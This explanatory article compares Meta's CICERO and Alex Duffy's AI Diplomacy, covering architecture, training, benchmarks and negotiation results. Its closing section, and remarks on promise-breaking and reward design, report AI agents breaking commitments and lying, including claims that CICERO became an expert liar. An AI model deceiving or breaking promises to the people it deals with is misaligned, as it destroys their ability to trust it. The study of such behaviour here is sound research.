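# Alex Duffy's AI Diplomacy and Meta's CICERO compared

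## What are the two projects, and how did Duffy compare them?

CICERO and AI Diplomacy are two artificial intelligence (AI) projects that use the board game Diplomacy, in which players succeed largely by persuading one another. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced CICERO in November 2022. CICERO was a single program that Meta trained for Diplomacy and entered in games against people. Alex Duffy and Tyler Marques launched AI Diplomacy in June 2025 at Every, a media company that also makes AI software. They had large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt, play one another without any training for the game. Both projects come up in arguments about whether AI systems will deceive when doing so gives them an advantage, and Duffy has briefly compared the two in print.

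### The game

Allan Calhamer published Diplomacy in 1959. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each starts with three armies or fleets, except Russia, which has four. The map has 34 marked places called supply centres, and the first player to hold 18 of them wins.

In each round, the players first talk, mostly in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at the same time. There are no dice. Every unit has a strength of one and the stronger side takes a contested place, so a power often needs an ally's support to beat an opponent, as Duffy's team explain in Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the project's launch page. Suppose an Italian army in Venice attacks an Austrian fleet in Trieste. The attack fails at one against one, but succeeds at two against one if a Russian army in Budapest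 supports it. Italy therefore has a reason to ask for help and Russia has a reason to promise it, but no rule obliges Russia to keep its promise, and Italy finds out whether it did only when the orders are revealed.

Players call the game with free negotiation full-press Diplomacy, and the game with none no-press.

Lies and broken promises are distinct here, though players tend to conflate them when they complain. A lie is a message that contradicts what the sender believes or plans when sending it. A broken promise is a commitment that the sender's later orders do not fulfil, whatever the sender planned when making it. If Russia offers Italy support at Trieste while already planning to march on Italy, the offer is a lie. If Russia means the offer but pulls the army back to defend after learning of a Turkish attack, Russia has broken a promise without lying. A player's orders are enough to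 identify a broken promise, but identifying a lie requires some record of what the player was planning.

### CICERO

Most AI research on Diplomacy before 2022 used the no-press game. Noam Brown, a computer scientist at Meta, started work on the full version in 2019 and expected success to take a decade, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. It took about three years. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented CICERO in *Science* as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy.

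Meta's researchers built CICERO specifically for Diplomacy, and it can play nothing else. Their data came from 125,261 games between people, and they fine-tuned an existing language model by training it further on the players' messages. They then joined that model to a separate planning engine that works out the moves. A commentary in Communications of the ACM described the design as "heavily prestructured", with specialised modules that its makers fixed before any learning took place.

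Meta tested CICERO on webDiplomacy.net, where people play Diplomacy online. The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told CICERO's opponents that they were playing against a program. Meta's researchers wanted to see whether it could pass for human, and they expected people to treat it differently if they knew. Meta reported that CICERO's average score was more than double that of the human players. At the launch, Meta (2022) explained that it also wanted CICERO's plans to be consistent with what CICERO told other players, but critics later cited the program as an example of AI deception.

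### AI Diplomacy

Duffy's project began much more casually. In the spring of 2025, he was leading AI training at Every when people on the social network X were discussing games as tests for LLMs, an idea the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already explored. Duffy wrote a basic version during a free weekend. His friend Marques, a developer, joined him and built the interface, and other researchers offered help.

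AI Diplomacy hardly worked at first. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) recalls games that froze and models that gave random orders, many of them against the rules. Then Sam Paech, an AI researcher among the volunteers, asked whether Duffy himself could play from the information the models were getting. Duffy could not, and the team rewrote the information in plain language. They were rebuilding the harness, the software that describes the game to a language model, collects its messages and orders, and keeps its notes.

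Every launched the project on 5 June 2025 with a live stream on Twitch, with the seven seats filled from a pool of 18 models. Almost 50,000 people watched, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). That October the project became a separate company, Good Start Labs, which uses games to evaluate AI models and produce training data for them.

Each model played as its maker had released it, with no fine-tuning for these games, and Duffy has confirmed that he gave them all more or less the same prompt, so that differences in play would reflect differences between models. Meta was trying to improve one player and measured success by how it did among people, whereas Duffy had no player of his own and could learn as much from a model that lost as from one that won. The two sets of results are also not on the same scale, because CICERO's scores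 place it among the human players of one website, while AI Diplomacy's show how LLMs did against other LLMs.

### Why Duffy chose a game

Duffy bases his case for the project on a complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. In *Benchmarks Are Memes*, a talk to a conference of AI engineers, Duffy (2025) argued that benchmarks have a life cycle. Someone has an idea for a test, other people adopt it, developers start training their models towards it, and eventually the models all do so well that people learn little from the difference between scores such as 96% and 98%.

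Duffy wants tests with five properties, and Diplomacy arguably has all of them. There should be several ways to do well. The test should be easy for small models and human onlookers to follow. Successful attempts should be usable as training data, so that if a model succeeds at something one time in ten, its successor succeeds nine times in ten. The test should get harder as models improve, which happens almost automatically when models compete, since their opponents improve too. Finally, the test should resemble real-world situations. The case for this last property is the weakest because Diplomacy is a war game with fixed rules and a single winner, although bargaining without enforcement is fairly common outside games.

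Duffy also wanted a spectator sport that would interest people who do not follow AI, such as his barber. He wanted to learn which models he could trust and which would win under pressure, but the last two aims conflict in Diplomacy. In Every's October 2025 interview *We Taught AI to Play Games*, Every co-founder Dan Shipper asked what lying in a game where players are supposed to lie can tell a developer about a model's trustworthiness elsewhere. Duffy answered that it depends on what the developer wants. He said a developer could tell the models never to lie, check their orders against their messages and reward those that keep their word. When Shipper asked whether honesty learned that way would carry over to other settings, Duffy offered an intuition about how large models share concepts between tasks, but he had no experiment to support it.

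### His comparison with CICERO

Duffy's fullest comparison of the two systems appears to be a single paragraph in a research paper he wrote with six colleagues. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) call CICERO the most notable work in the field. They attribute its human-level play to the combination of a language model with planning algorithms, but say it required "extensive training on human demonstration data and specialized architectural components". They write that their own harness needs no training specific to the game. The same paragraph appears in the first version of the paper (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025).

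The comparison concerns who can afford to do this kind of research, and on that point it is strong. Duffy and colleagues report that a model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) can play a game through to a win for about a dollar, or on a home computer. That model is nearly nine times as large as CICERO's language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, but the harness removes the need to collect human games, fine-tune the model or build a planning engine.

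*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, found that CICERO's strength lay more in strategy than in communication. Duffy and colleagues take this to suggest that specialised training in communication may matter less than people had thought. That may be true, but the inference is doubtful, because CICERO's strategic strength also came from a specialised component, its planning engine, and AI Diplomacy has nothing equivalent. The finding gives little reason to expect that a general-purpose model without such an engine would play at CICERO's level, and Duffy and colleagues do not test the two against each other.

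The paper also does not discuss that CICERO's opponents were people, that Meta tried to keep its messages honest, or the charge that it deceived people anyway. The last omission is a little surprising, because the paper reports how often LLMs break promises.

Duffy added nothing about CICERO in his talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025. The forerunners he named were AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. He admired them because the best human players wanted to face them and learn from them. Neither system had to negotiate with its opponents, so CICERO would have been the closer precedent. Summify's *Launching AI Diplomacy*, a machine-made summary of his interview that month with the podcast Latent Space, lists Dota, Go and chess as earlier examples, but not CICERO. A summary can omit a passing remark, so this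 is weak evidence that he never mentioned it. Still, his published comparison seems to be just that one paragraph about training.

### The claim to be first

Duffy and colleagues also claim to be first, but their two versions of the claim disagree. In the abstract, they present the first harness that lets any off-the-shelf LLM, including one that runs locally, play full-press Diplomacy without fine-tuning, and they say that earlier work needed either fine-tuning or frontier models, the most capable models of their day. In their review of related work, they make the broader claim that all existing approaches "still require some form of domain-specific training".

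The broader statement is wrong. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues had LLMs negotiate and give orders using prompts alone almost two years earlier, in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023). They used a variant of the game that rewards disarming, since players earn points for holding more supply centres than units, and nobody wins outright. Their prompt gave each model the rules, the board state, recent orders and the messages so far, and the model replied with private reasoning, orders and messages to the other players. They tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, with three rounds of messages per turn. They also ran the same set-up on standard Diplomacy, without the instructions for the variant. They name CICERO as the inspiration for their agents.

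A second example, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), appeared a few months before Duffy's launch. It tested LLMs on a set of planning and social tasks that included Diplomacy with negotiation, and it used the same open-source game engine as AI Diplomacy. It also did not fine-tune the models for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* cites neither study. It does cite *Richelieu* (2024), an LLM agent that improves by playing against itself and uses no human games, which could at least be described as "domain-specific training".

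The abstract's narrower wording holds up better. Yao and colleagues screened their models for basic skill at Diplomacy, let only some attempt the full task, and left the game out of their overall scores because few models played it well. Their main Diplomacy results come from games with four LLMs, not seven. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 did best on the measure of cooperation, while many of the others did no better than a player choosing moves at random. Llama 2 is an awkward case for Duffy and colleagues, since anyone could download it and it was not a frontier model. But the version Mukobi and colleagues used had 70 billion parameters, about three times as many as the 24-billion-parameter models on which Duffy and colleagues base their claim. This defence works only if the comparison is with those 24-billion-parameter models, because *Democratizing Diplomacy* also lists a later Llama model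 with 70 billion parameters among its small ones.

Duffy described the history more accurately in the October interview than he and his co-authors had in the paper. He told Shipper that existing research had shown large models could play, and that other work had got GPT-4 to the point where it could "barely play". He said his own team was the first to make Diplomacy playable by small models, though he was announcing his company's funding at the time and had good reason to claim more. Neither *Welfare Diplomacy* nor *SPIN-Bench* contradicts that account if "small" means about 24 billion parameters.

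## How does each system choose its moves and messages?

CICERO's planning engine settles the moves and its language model puts them into words, whereas in AI Diplomacy one general-purpose model does both jobs.

### What CICERO learned from human games

Meta's data included 40,408 human games with conversation, about a third of the total, and these contained about 12.9 million messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe training CICERO's language model on these messages to predict what a player would write next, given the board, the recent orders, the player's conversations so far and a skill rating from one to five. In CICERO's own games, they always set the rating to five so that the model would imitate strong players.

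The planning engine could not have steered a conversation if the model had only imitated human messages, so the researchers added another input, the intent, which is a set of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to. If the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

The human games weren't labelled with intents, so the researchers had to infer them. A player's orders are a poor guide, because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. The researchers therefore trained another model to read a conversation and predict the moves it implied. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), they kept dishonest examples out of that model's training by giving each turn a "lie score", based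 on how likely it was that a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would follow, and dropping the worst 5% of turns.

To label a message, Meta's researchers cut the conversation off just after it and added a line from each player saying that the orders were in. This made the model predict moves as if the message were a settled agreement. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the predicted moves contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version of the method.

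These labels are the basis of CICERO's limited honesty. If a player in one of the old games promised support and then attacked, the label would normally still show the support, because the message implied it. The language model therefore learned to write messages that match the intent it is given, even from games in which people lied. Its messages are honest only if the planning engine gives it CICERO's real plan.

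### Predicting and planning

At the start of a turn, CICERO predicts what every player will do. A model trained on the human games assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might choose, based on the board and CICERO's conversations. There are too many possible sets to examine them all, so CICERO keeps 35 for each player. Some candidates come from a second model, which learned by playing against itself without conversation and sometimes finds good moves that people would miss.

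Relying on imitation to choose moves would be risky. Meta (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad CICERO has agreed to move its unit out of Paris, when CICERO made no such agreement. In the human games, people wrote such messages only after a real agreement, so a program that only imitates them might leave Paris open.

The planning engine deals with this by assuming that players want good results but also tend to play as people usually do. The researchers call the algorithm piKL. Let τ be the probabilities from the imitation model and π the probabilities that the algorithm is looking for. It chooses the π that maximises

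u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected result. KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. It is the sum of π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all moves a, and it is zero when π and τ are identical. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from τ.

If the other players' choices stay fixed, the problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative for each move to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives

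π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ)

As a made-up example, suppose a player can either hold or attack. People in this situation hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but holding is worth 0.3 and attacking 0.5. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.8·exp(0.3) ≈ 1.08 for holding and 0.2·exp(0.5) ≈ 0.33 for attacking, so the predicted probabilities are about 77% for holding and 23% for attacking. At λ = 0.1, the weights are about 16.1 and 29.7, and the probabilities become about 35% and 65%. Lowering λ moves the prediction away from human habit and towards the move with the higher value.

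Each player's best move depends on what the others do, so the algorithm works in repeated rounds. In each round, it works out each player's response to the current predictions and averages it with the earlier rounds. CICERO does this separately with each opponent because conversations are private. If it has agreed with Austria on an attack, its prediction for Turkey must not assume that Turkey knows. It then combines the results into one forecast for the whole board.

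The predictions use six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, to allow for different kinds of player. CICERO also uses these predictions to handle lying. It predicts whether a sender will act on a message, given what people usually do after such messages and what the sender would gain by doing something else, but has no step that judges whether the message is true.

The values in u come from a model trained through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play. The penalty addresses a problem Bakhtin and colleagues had found in earlier work on Diplomacy without conversation. A program trained purely by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned what human allies expect.

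CICERO picks its own move by taking the one with the highest u(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003, rather than drawing at random from π. This keeps its messages consistent with its orders, since a program that drew at random could describe one move and then play another. Because λ is so small, human habit has little influence on the choice. In the example above, CICERO would attack every time. It would hold only if the advantage of attacking over holding were less than about 0.004, on a scale where winning the game is worth 1.

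### From plan to message

CICERO's half of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. The other player's half is whichever of that player's plausible moves would help CICERO most, so it is often a request or a suggestion. Bakhtin and colleagues show how much the intent affects messages, using a position in which CICERO plays England and writes to France. CICERO asked France to support its army in Belgium when it planned to take Belgium itself, but offered support when it planned to help France take it.

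CICERO's language model generates several candidate messages, and a series of filters removes the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real messages from deliberately corrupted ones, screen for nonsense. They rejected 53% of candidates in CICERO's tournament games, according to Brown and colleagues. Another filter estimates how likely CICERO's planned move looks before and after the message, and rejects the message if the move becomes clearly less likely. This filter removed about 19% of candidates in live games.

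Another filter reduces the risk that a message based on CICERO's plans will warn a player of an attack. CICERO estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages. If the expected results differ enough, it drops the worst three. This lets CICERO keep quiet about an attack without having to say anything false, although a player who gets a friendly message about something else may still feel misled.

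CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. In one example, CICERO was France and had offered England a truce, to which England could give three possible replies. When England agreed to withdraw, CICERO predicted an 85% chance that England would do so and pulled its own fleet back. When England replied with distrust, CICERO predicted an attack and sent its fleet against Edinburgh. When England agreed on condition that France also moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdrew the fleet but kept its armies on the coast, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

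### The same turn in Duffy's harness

Duffy's first version gave the models tables of every territory, every unit and every possible move, and these tables grew longer each turn. After Paech asked whether a person could play from them, the team replaced them with summaries of who held what and which moves mattered. The team also began to ask what else people keep in mind when they play, which Duffy says is why they added private diaries and ratings of the other players.

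A turn now begins with a text description that the harness builds from the game engine's data. For an Italian army in Venice, the description lists the neighbouring territories, the Austrian fleet in Trieste and the route to the nearest supply centre that Italy does not control. The harness works out these routes separately for armies and fleets, since armies cannot cross water on their own. The model also receives its goals, its recent diary entries and a list of legal orders.

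The list shows how the model's units can move and support one another, but not how they can support other players' units. The standard prompt in the appendix to Duffy and colleagues' paper instructs the model to work that out for itself. The description of the board does show which foreign units could support the model's own moves. The harness therefore gives a model more help in asking for support than in providing it, which is odd in a game where so many agreements are promises of support.

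The models then negotiate in rounds, three per turn in the main tests. They all write at the same time, so a reply has to wait for the next round. Each message goes either to one player or to everyone. Afterwards, each model writes a summary for its own later use because, according to the prompt, it will not see the full conversation when it chooses its orders. The summary records what the players agreed, the model's plans for the turn and its updated goals. Its instructions are to list the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". The model also rates every other player on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2), as Duffy and colleagues explain.

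Finally, the model reasons about its moves in writing and gives its orders in a fixed format. If it takes more than 30 seconds, or its answer is unreadable or contains an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails too, the default is to stay silent in negotiations and to hold position when giving orders. This keeps the game going, but it can break a promise by accident, because a model that has promised support and cannot write a valid support order may end up holding instead.

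### When the plan is fixed

CICERO makes a plan before it writes a message, whereas the AI Diplomacy harness has the model send its messages first and only then prompts it for what it intends to do in response. The model may already have a plan when it starts negotiating, since it has its goals and old diary entries, but the harness does not require one. The harness also never compares the diary, messages and orders, so it would let a model playing Germany promise France peace, write in its diary that it would keep the promise, and then attack.

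CICERO's messages are tied more closely to its planned moves, but the language model sometimes departs from its intent, and the filters miss some of these cases. CICERO's plans also change after it has sent a message, and then only the τ term draws it back towards what it said earlier. Since λ is 0.003, a small gain is usually enough to outweigh that term. CICERO can therefore make an offer that matches its plan and break it a minute later because another player has sent it a message.

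The looser design has advantages. CICERO's intents contain only moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them little control over when it asked questions, explained its reasons or revealed information. CICERO also didn't consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. A general-purpose model can at least write about all of these things, and the harness prompts it to think about its relationships every turn. But the harness doesn't calculate what a move is worth or predict how the other players will respond, so the model has to do both in its own reasoning. The two designs also leave different records for anyone investigating deception, because CICERO's plans are sets of moves and the models' diaries are text they wrote themselves.

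### Training on the game after all

AI Diplomacy's claim to need no training for the game applies to its harness. In a later article, *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, Duffy (2026) reports that his company, Good Start Labs, fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. He says the model improved by more than 10% on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also did better on Tau2, a test of customer support, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial operations.

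Duffy also worked on a technical study of this kind of training, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study describes a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The model played in groups of 16 games, and the training favoured whatever it had done in games that scored above the group's average. Unlike CICERO's training, this training used no human games. It cost about $30,000, whereas Duffy and colleagues advertise the harness at a dollar a game. The model improved in only one of the two training runs that Yan and colleagues examined.

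The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained and lost one for each it gave up, with a bonus for holding more centres than it started with. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during the turns when players move, regardless of content. Duffy had told Shipper that a developer could reward models for keeping their word, but this scheme did not. The model earned the same 0.02 points for a promise whether it kept or broke it, and if it broke one to take a supply centre, it earned at least fifty times as much for the centre.

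The training also had no penalty for drifting away from the original model, whereas Meta used one to keep CICERO's self-play close to human habits. Some odd behaviour followed, including a Napoleonic persona with royal titles and sudden switches into foreign languages, which Yan and colleagues found helped distinguish early training from late.

Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, a set of notes on a trained version of the model, gives figures for what appears to be the successful run. In December 2025, the model played 3,184 games as France against six copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast. Its average number of supply centres rose from 3.9 to 4.9, and its average reward rose from 2.2 to 7.0. The gain in supply centres is the better measure of its play, because the model could also raise its reward by sending more messages, and the number of steps per game nearly doubled. The run stopped after 25 of 240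 planned updates. Good Start Labs had no separate evaluation of the run and warns that the figures are training rewards, so the claim that Diplomacy made the model better at customer support relies on Duffy's own report.

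## How well did each system negotiate?

A player can do well at Diplomacy by writing persuasive messages, choosing good moves, or both. Most published results for CICERO and AI Diplomacy are game scores, which reflect both, so the few experiments that separate them are the best evidence about negotiation.

### CICERO's league games

Meta entered CICERO in 40 games of an online "blitz" league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took less than two hours. CICERO faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to about 100%, so an average player would get about 14%. CICERO finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won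 an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The fast format may have helped CICERO. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that hurried opponents overlooked its inconsistent messages because people make similar mistakes. The researchers expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder.

Experts also rated messages written for 126 game situations, before CICERO's filters had removed any. They judged 37% of CICERO's messages to be notably good by the standard of an average person, compared with 21% for a version of the language model that saw neither the board nor an intent. CICERO's planning improved its writing, but the experts did not measure whether the messages would have changed anyone's moves.

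### Persuasion in games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this in 24 games with players from Diplomacy forums, whom they paid at least $70 for about three hours. Each game had two to four people, who knew they were facing a program, and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. Most games ended after 14 movement turns of ten minutes each.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centres than human players did with each of the seven powers, with a lead ranging from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

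To detect persuasion, the researchers had to know what players intended before they talked. They asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation and used CICERO's logged intents. To compare the messages with the orders, they annotated 8,878 passages from earlier human games in abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who is doing what, and trained a parser on these annotations. If Germany agrees to move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, the parser should extract that move from the conversation.

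Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany goes to Sweden. The researchers count that as successful persuasion. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but then attacks England in Norway, they count that as a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
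| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and CICERO each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but people were about twice as successful at persuading other people. Part of that gap may come from distrust of a program rather than from worse messages. Players' accuracy at identifying CICERO (an F-score, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. They also suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Unlike these players, CICERO's opponents in the 2022 league were not warned that a program was playing, so it may have been more persuasive there.

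The evidence on lying is weaker. People marked 318 of their own 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%, but CICERO did not label its messages, so it has no matching figure. The only direct comparison is the rate of broken commitments, which includes honest changes of plan. Experts checked a sample of about 4,800 messages and found that only about half of those the parser had flagged were broken commitments. The parser also missed false offers of alliance, because it looked only for specific moves. CICERO probably broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but these numbers are too rough to say by how much.

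People lied to CICERO more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, which lowers the ratio between the rates from about six to less than three.

### Did CICERO need to talk?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which every player was a copy of CICERO. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three used ordinary language. In another third, only the parts about moves got through, and in the rest, their messages were picked at random from old human games.

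The type of message CICERO sent made no significant difference to how many supply centres it won. The best version, which sent messages only about moves, won 0.2 more centres than the version with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is good evidence that CICERO's strength lies mainly in its strategy, but the messages went only to copies of CICERO, which was harder to persuade than humans in the games that included both. A better test would restrict CICERO's messages in games against people, which Wongkamjan and colleagues list as a future experiment.

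Meta also built Diplodocus, a program for no-press Diplomacy, which is played without conversation. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, recalls that Diplodocus often gave up areas people would consider vital in order to push into places that were easier to defend. He suspected that experienced players, including himself, could improve their average results by learning from it.

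### Duffy's benchmark

The launch games, which Duffy recounted in Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), pitted different models against one another, so a model's result depended partly on its opponents. Duffy and colleagues' later benchmark keeps the opponents the same. Each model plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Each turn has three rounds of negotiation, and a game without a winner ends in the game year 1925.

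A model's score is the year in which it is eliminated, or 1925 if it survives, plus the number of supply centres it holds when its game ends. A winner also gets a point for every year left before 1925. The published scores imply that years count from 1900, so a model that survives to 1925 with ten centres scores 25 + 10 = 35. A model that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

In the August 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 came first of 12 models with 41.2 points, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. The top six models were within about three points of one another, and the margins of error were about as large, so their order is uncertain. Google's Gemma-3-12B came last with 29.4. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so Gemma's score is about what France, which starts with three centres, would get for lasting until 1925 with four or five.

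The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. It suggests that generally capable models tend to do better, but Arena ratings account for only about 42% of the variation in scores. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest Arena rating of the 12 models and still came sixth. It also beat Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, which counts against the claim that performance rises clearly with size. The correlation also doesn't show how well the models negotiated, since a capable model might do well through its moves alone.

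Many of the models had trouble with the rules. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid, a rate that Duffy and colleagues call "quite high" but to be expected from models not trained for the game.

### How much the prompt matters

The benchmark uses a simple prompt because Duffy and colleagues wanted to see how models play by default. Small models are very passive by default. With the original prompt, 58.9% of orders from Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, were holds, which leave a unit in place.

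The team tried three increasingly aggressive prompts. The first listed priorities, starting with support for the model's own attacks, and cut holds to 45.8%. The second encouraged risk and cut them to 40.8%. The third included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", compared the model's units to conquistadors, and cut holds to 24.1%. With that prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten, and captured nearly twice as many supply centres. Ten games is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

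The aggressive prompts mainly changed how the models moved, so a low benchmark score may reflect timid play more than poor diplomacy. A different prompt could also change the ranking, because models don't all respond alike. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that aggressive prompting turned GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a formidable player, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without it.

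Duffy and colleagues also replayed single turns many times to test smaller changes. Models gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the list of legal moves in a short form, and when it left out past orders, which they tended to copy. Adding an explanation of support orders with 12 examples mostly improved ordinary moves and did little for support orders.

### Turning negotiation off

One of Duffy's experiments comes close to separating negotiation from tactics. The other players rated o3 more favourably than Kimi-K2, even though o3 usually built up a large military. Duffy and colleagues suspected that friendships were limiting o3's performance by making it less likely to take territory from its allies, so they ran the benchmark again for both models without negotiation.

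Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 2% of the time. With messages, o3 led by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79), which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues conclude that o3 does better when "unconstrained by negotiated obligations".

The idea is plausible, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. The change in o3's lead was about 2.5 points, and the two p-values imply a standard error of nearly three points, so chance could easily account for it. Even if the change is real, negotiation may have helped Kimi-K2 instead of hurting o3, and the reported gap between them does not show which.

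The ratings also don't test the explanation well, because they record what other players thought of o3, not how loyal o3 was to them. A more direct test would be to look for good attacks that o3 passed up against players it rated as allies. That test would also need to include more than two models and opponents other than Devstral-Small.

### Why the results do not give a ranking

CICERO's 25.8% is its average share of a game, while o3's 41.2 points come from a scoring system that rewards survival, supply centres and quick wins. Playing well against Devstral-Small may also require little of the skill needed to persuade an experienced person.

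The games also differ in length and in how much players can say. Most of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games last 14 movement turns, or seven game years, whereas a benchmark game can last 25 years. In the league, CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game and could reply at any time within the five minutes. The LLMs can send messages only in the three simultaneous rounds each turn. They also always play France, which was the strongest power when copies of CICERO played each other, so their scores may be higher than they would be with other countries.

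Newer results do not fill the gap. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a page from a company that sells AI tests, ranks 15 models, with Gemini-3-Pro first at 60%, o3 at 58% and Opus-4.5 at 57%. The page does not explain what the percentages measure or how the games worked, so the rankings are little use for comparison. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes games among seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6, on a map of ancient China with 27 supply centres. Because every player was the same model, these games cannot show whether it is better than another. The 2025 benchmark scores are for models that their makers have since replaced.

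The closest comparison between untrained LLMs and people concerns negotiating style. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three small and medium-sized models write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All three models fell short of people at reassuring the other player and sharing personal thoughts. Fine-tuning on messages from successful human players made them more humanlike.

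In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. The tactics may not have caused the gains, since players in strong positions may have more to talk about. Li and colleagues did not have the models play any games, so it is unclear whether a more humanlike style would help the models win.

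No one appears to have published a full-press Diplomacy match between an LLM not trained for the game and either CICERO or people. *DipLLM* (2025) uses a fine-tuned Llama model and leaves out negotiation. A match against CICERO should be feasible, since Meta has released the program and both Wongkamjan's and Duffy's teams built their games on an engine by the researcher Philip Paquette.

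## Did the systems deceive, and how do we know?

### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta knew that people often lie in Diplomacy, but they write that they achieved human-level play by controlling CICERO's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim on Twitter. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes him as writing that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind...".

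The claim relied on CICERO's intents, which tied each message to its current plan. But the researchers admit that its messages sometimes contradicted that plan. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its planned moves, and in a separate test the filter for contradictions caught 65% of them. If both figures held in live games, about 3% of the messages CICERO sent, or around 160 of the 5,277 in the league, would have contradicted its plan.

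The design also did little to keep promises about later turns honest. An intent could include future moves, but these came from a model that imitates people, not from the planning engine. CICERO therefore had no plan of its own for next year that its promises could match.

### The case against CICERO

Peter Park, an AI researcher, told Courthouse News that it seemed "very suspicious" for a program so good at Diplomacy to be largely honest. He and four colleagues examined the game data Meta had released. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) concluded that CICERO had become "an expert liar".

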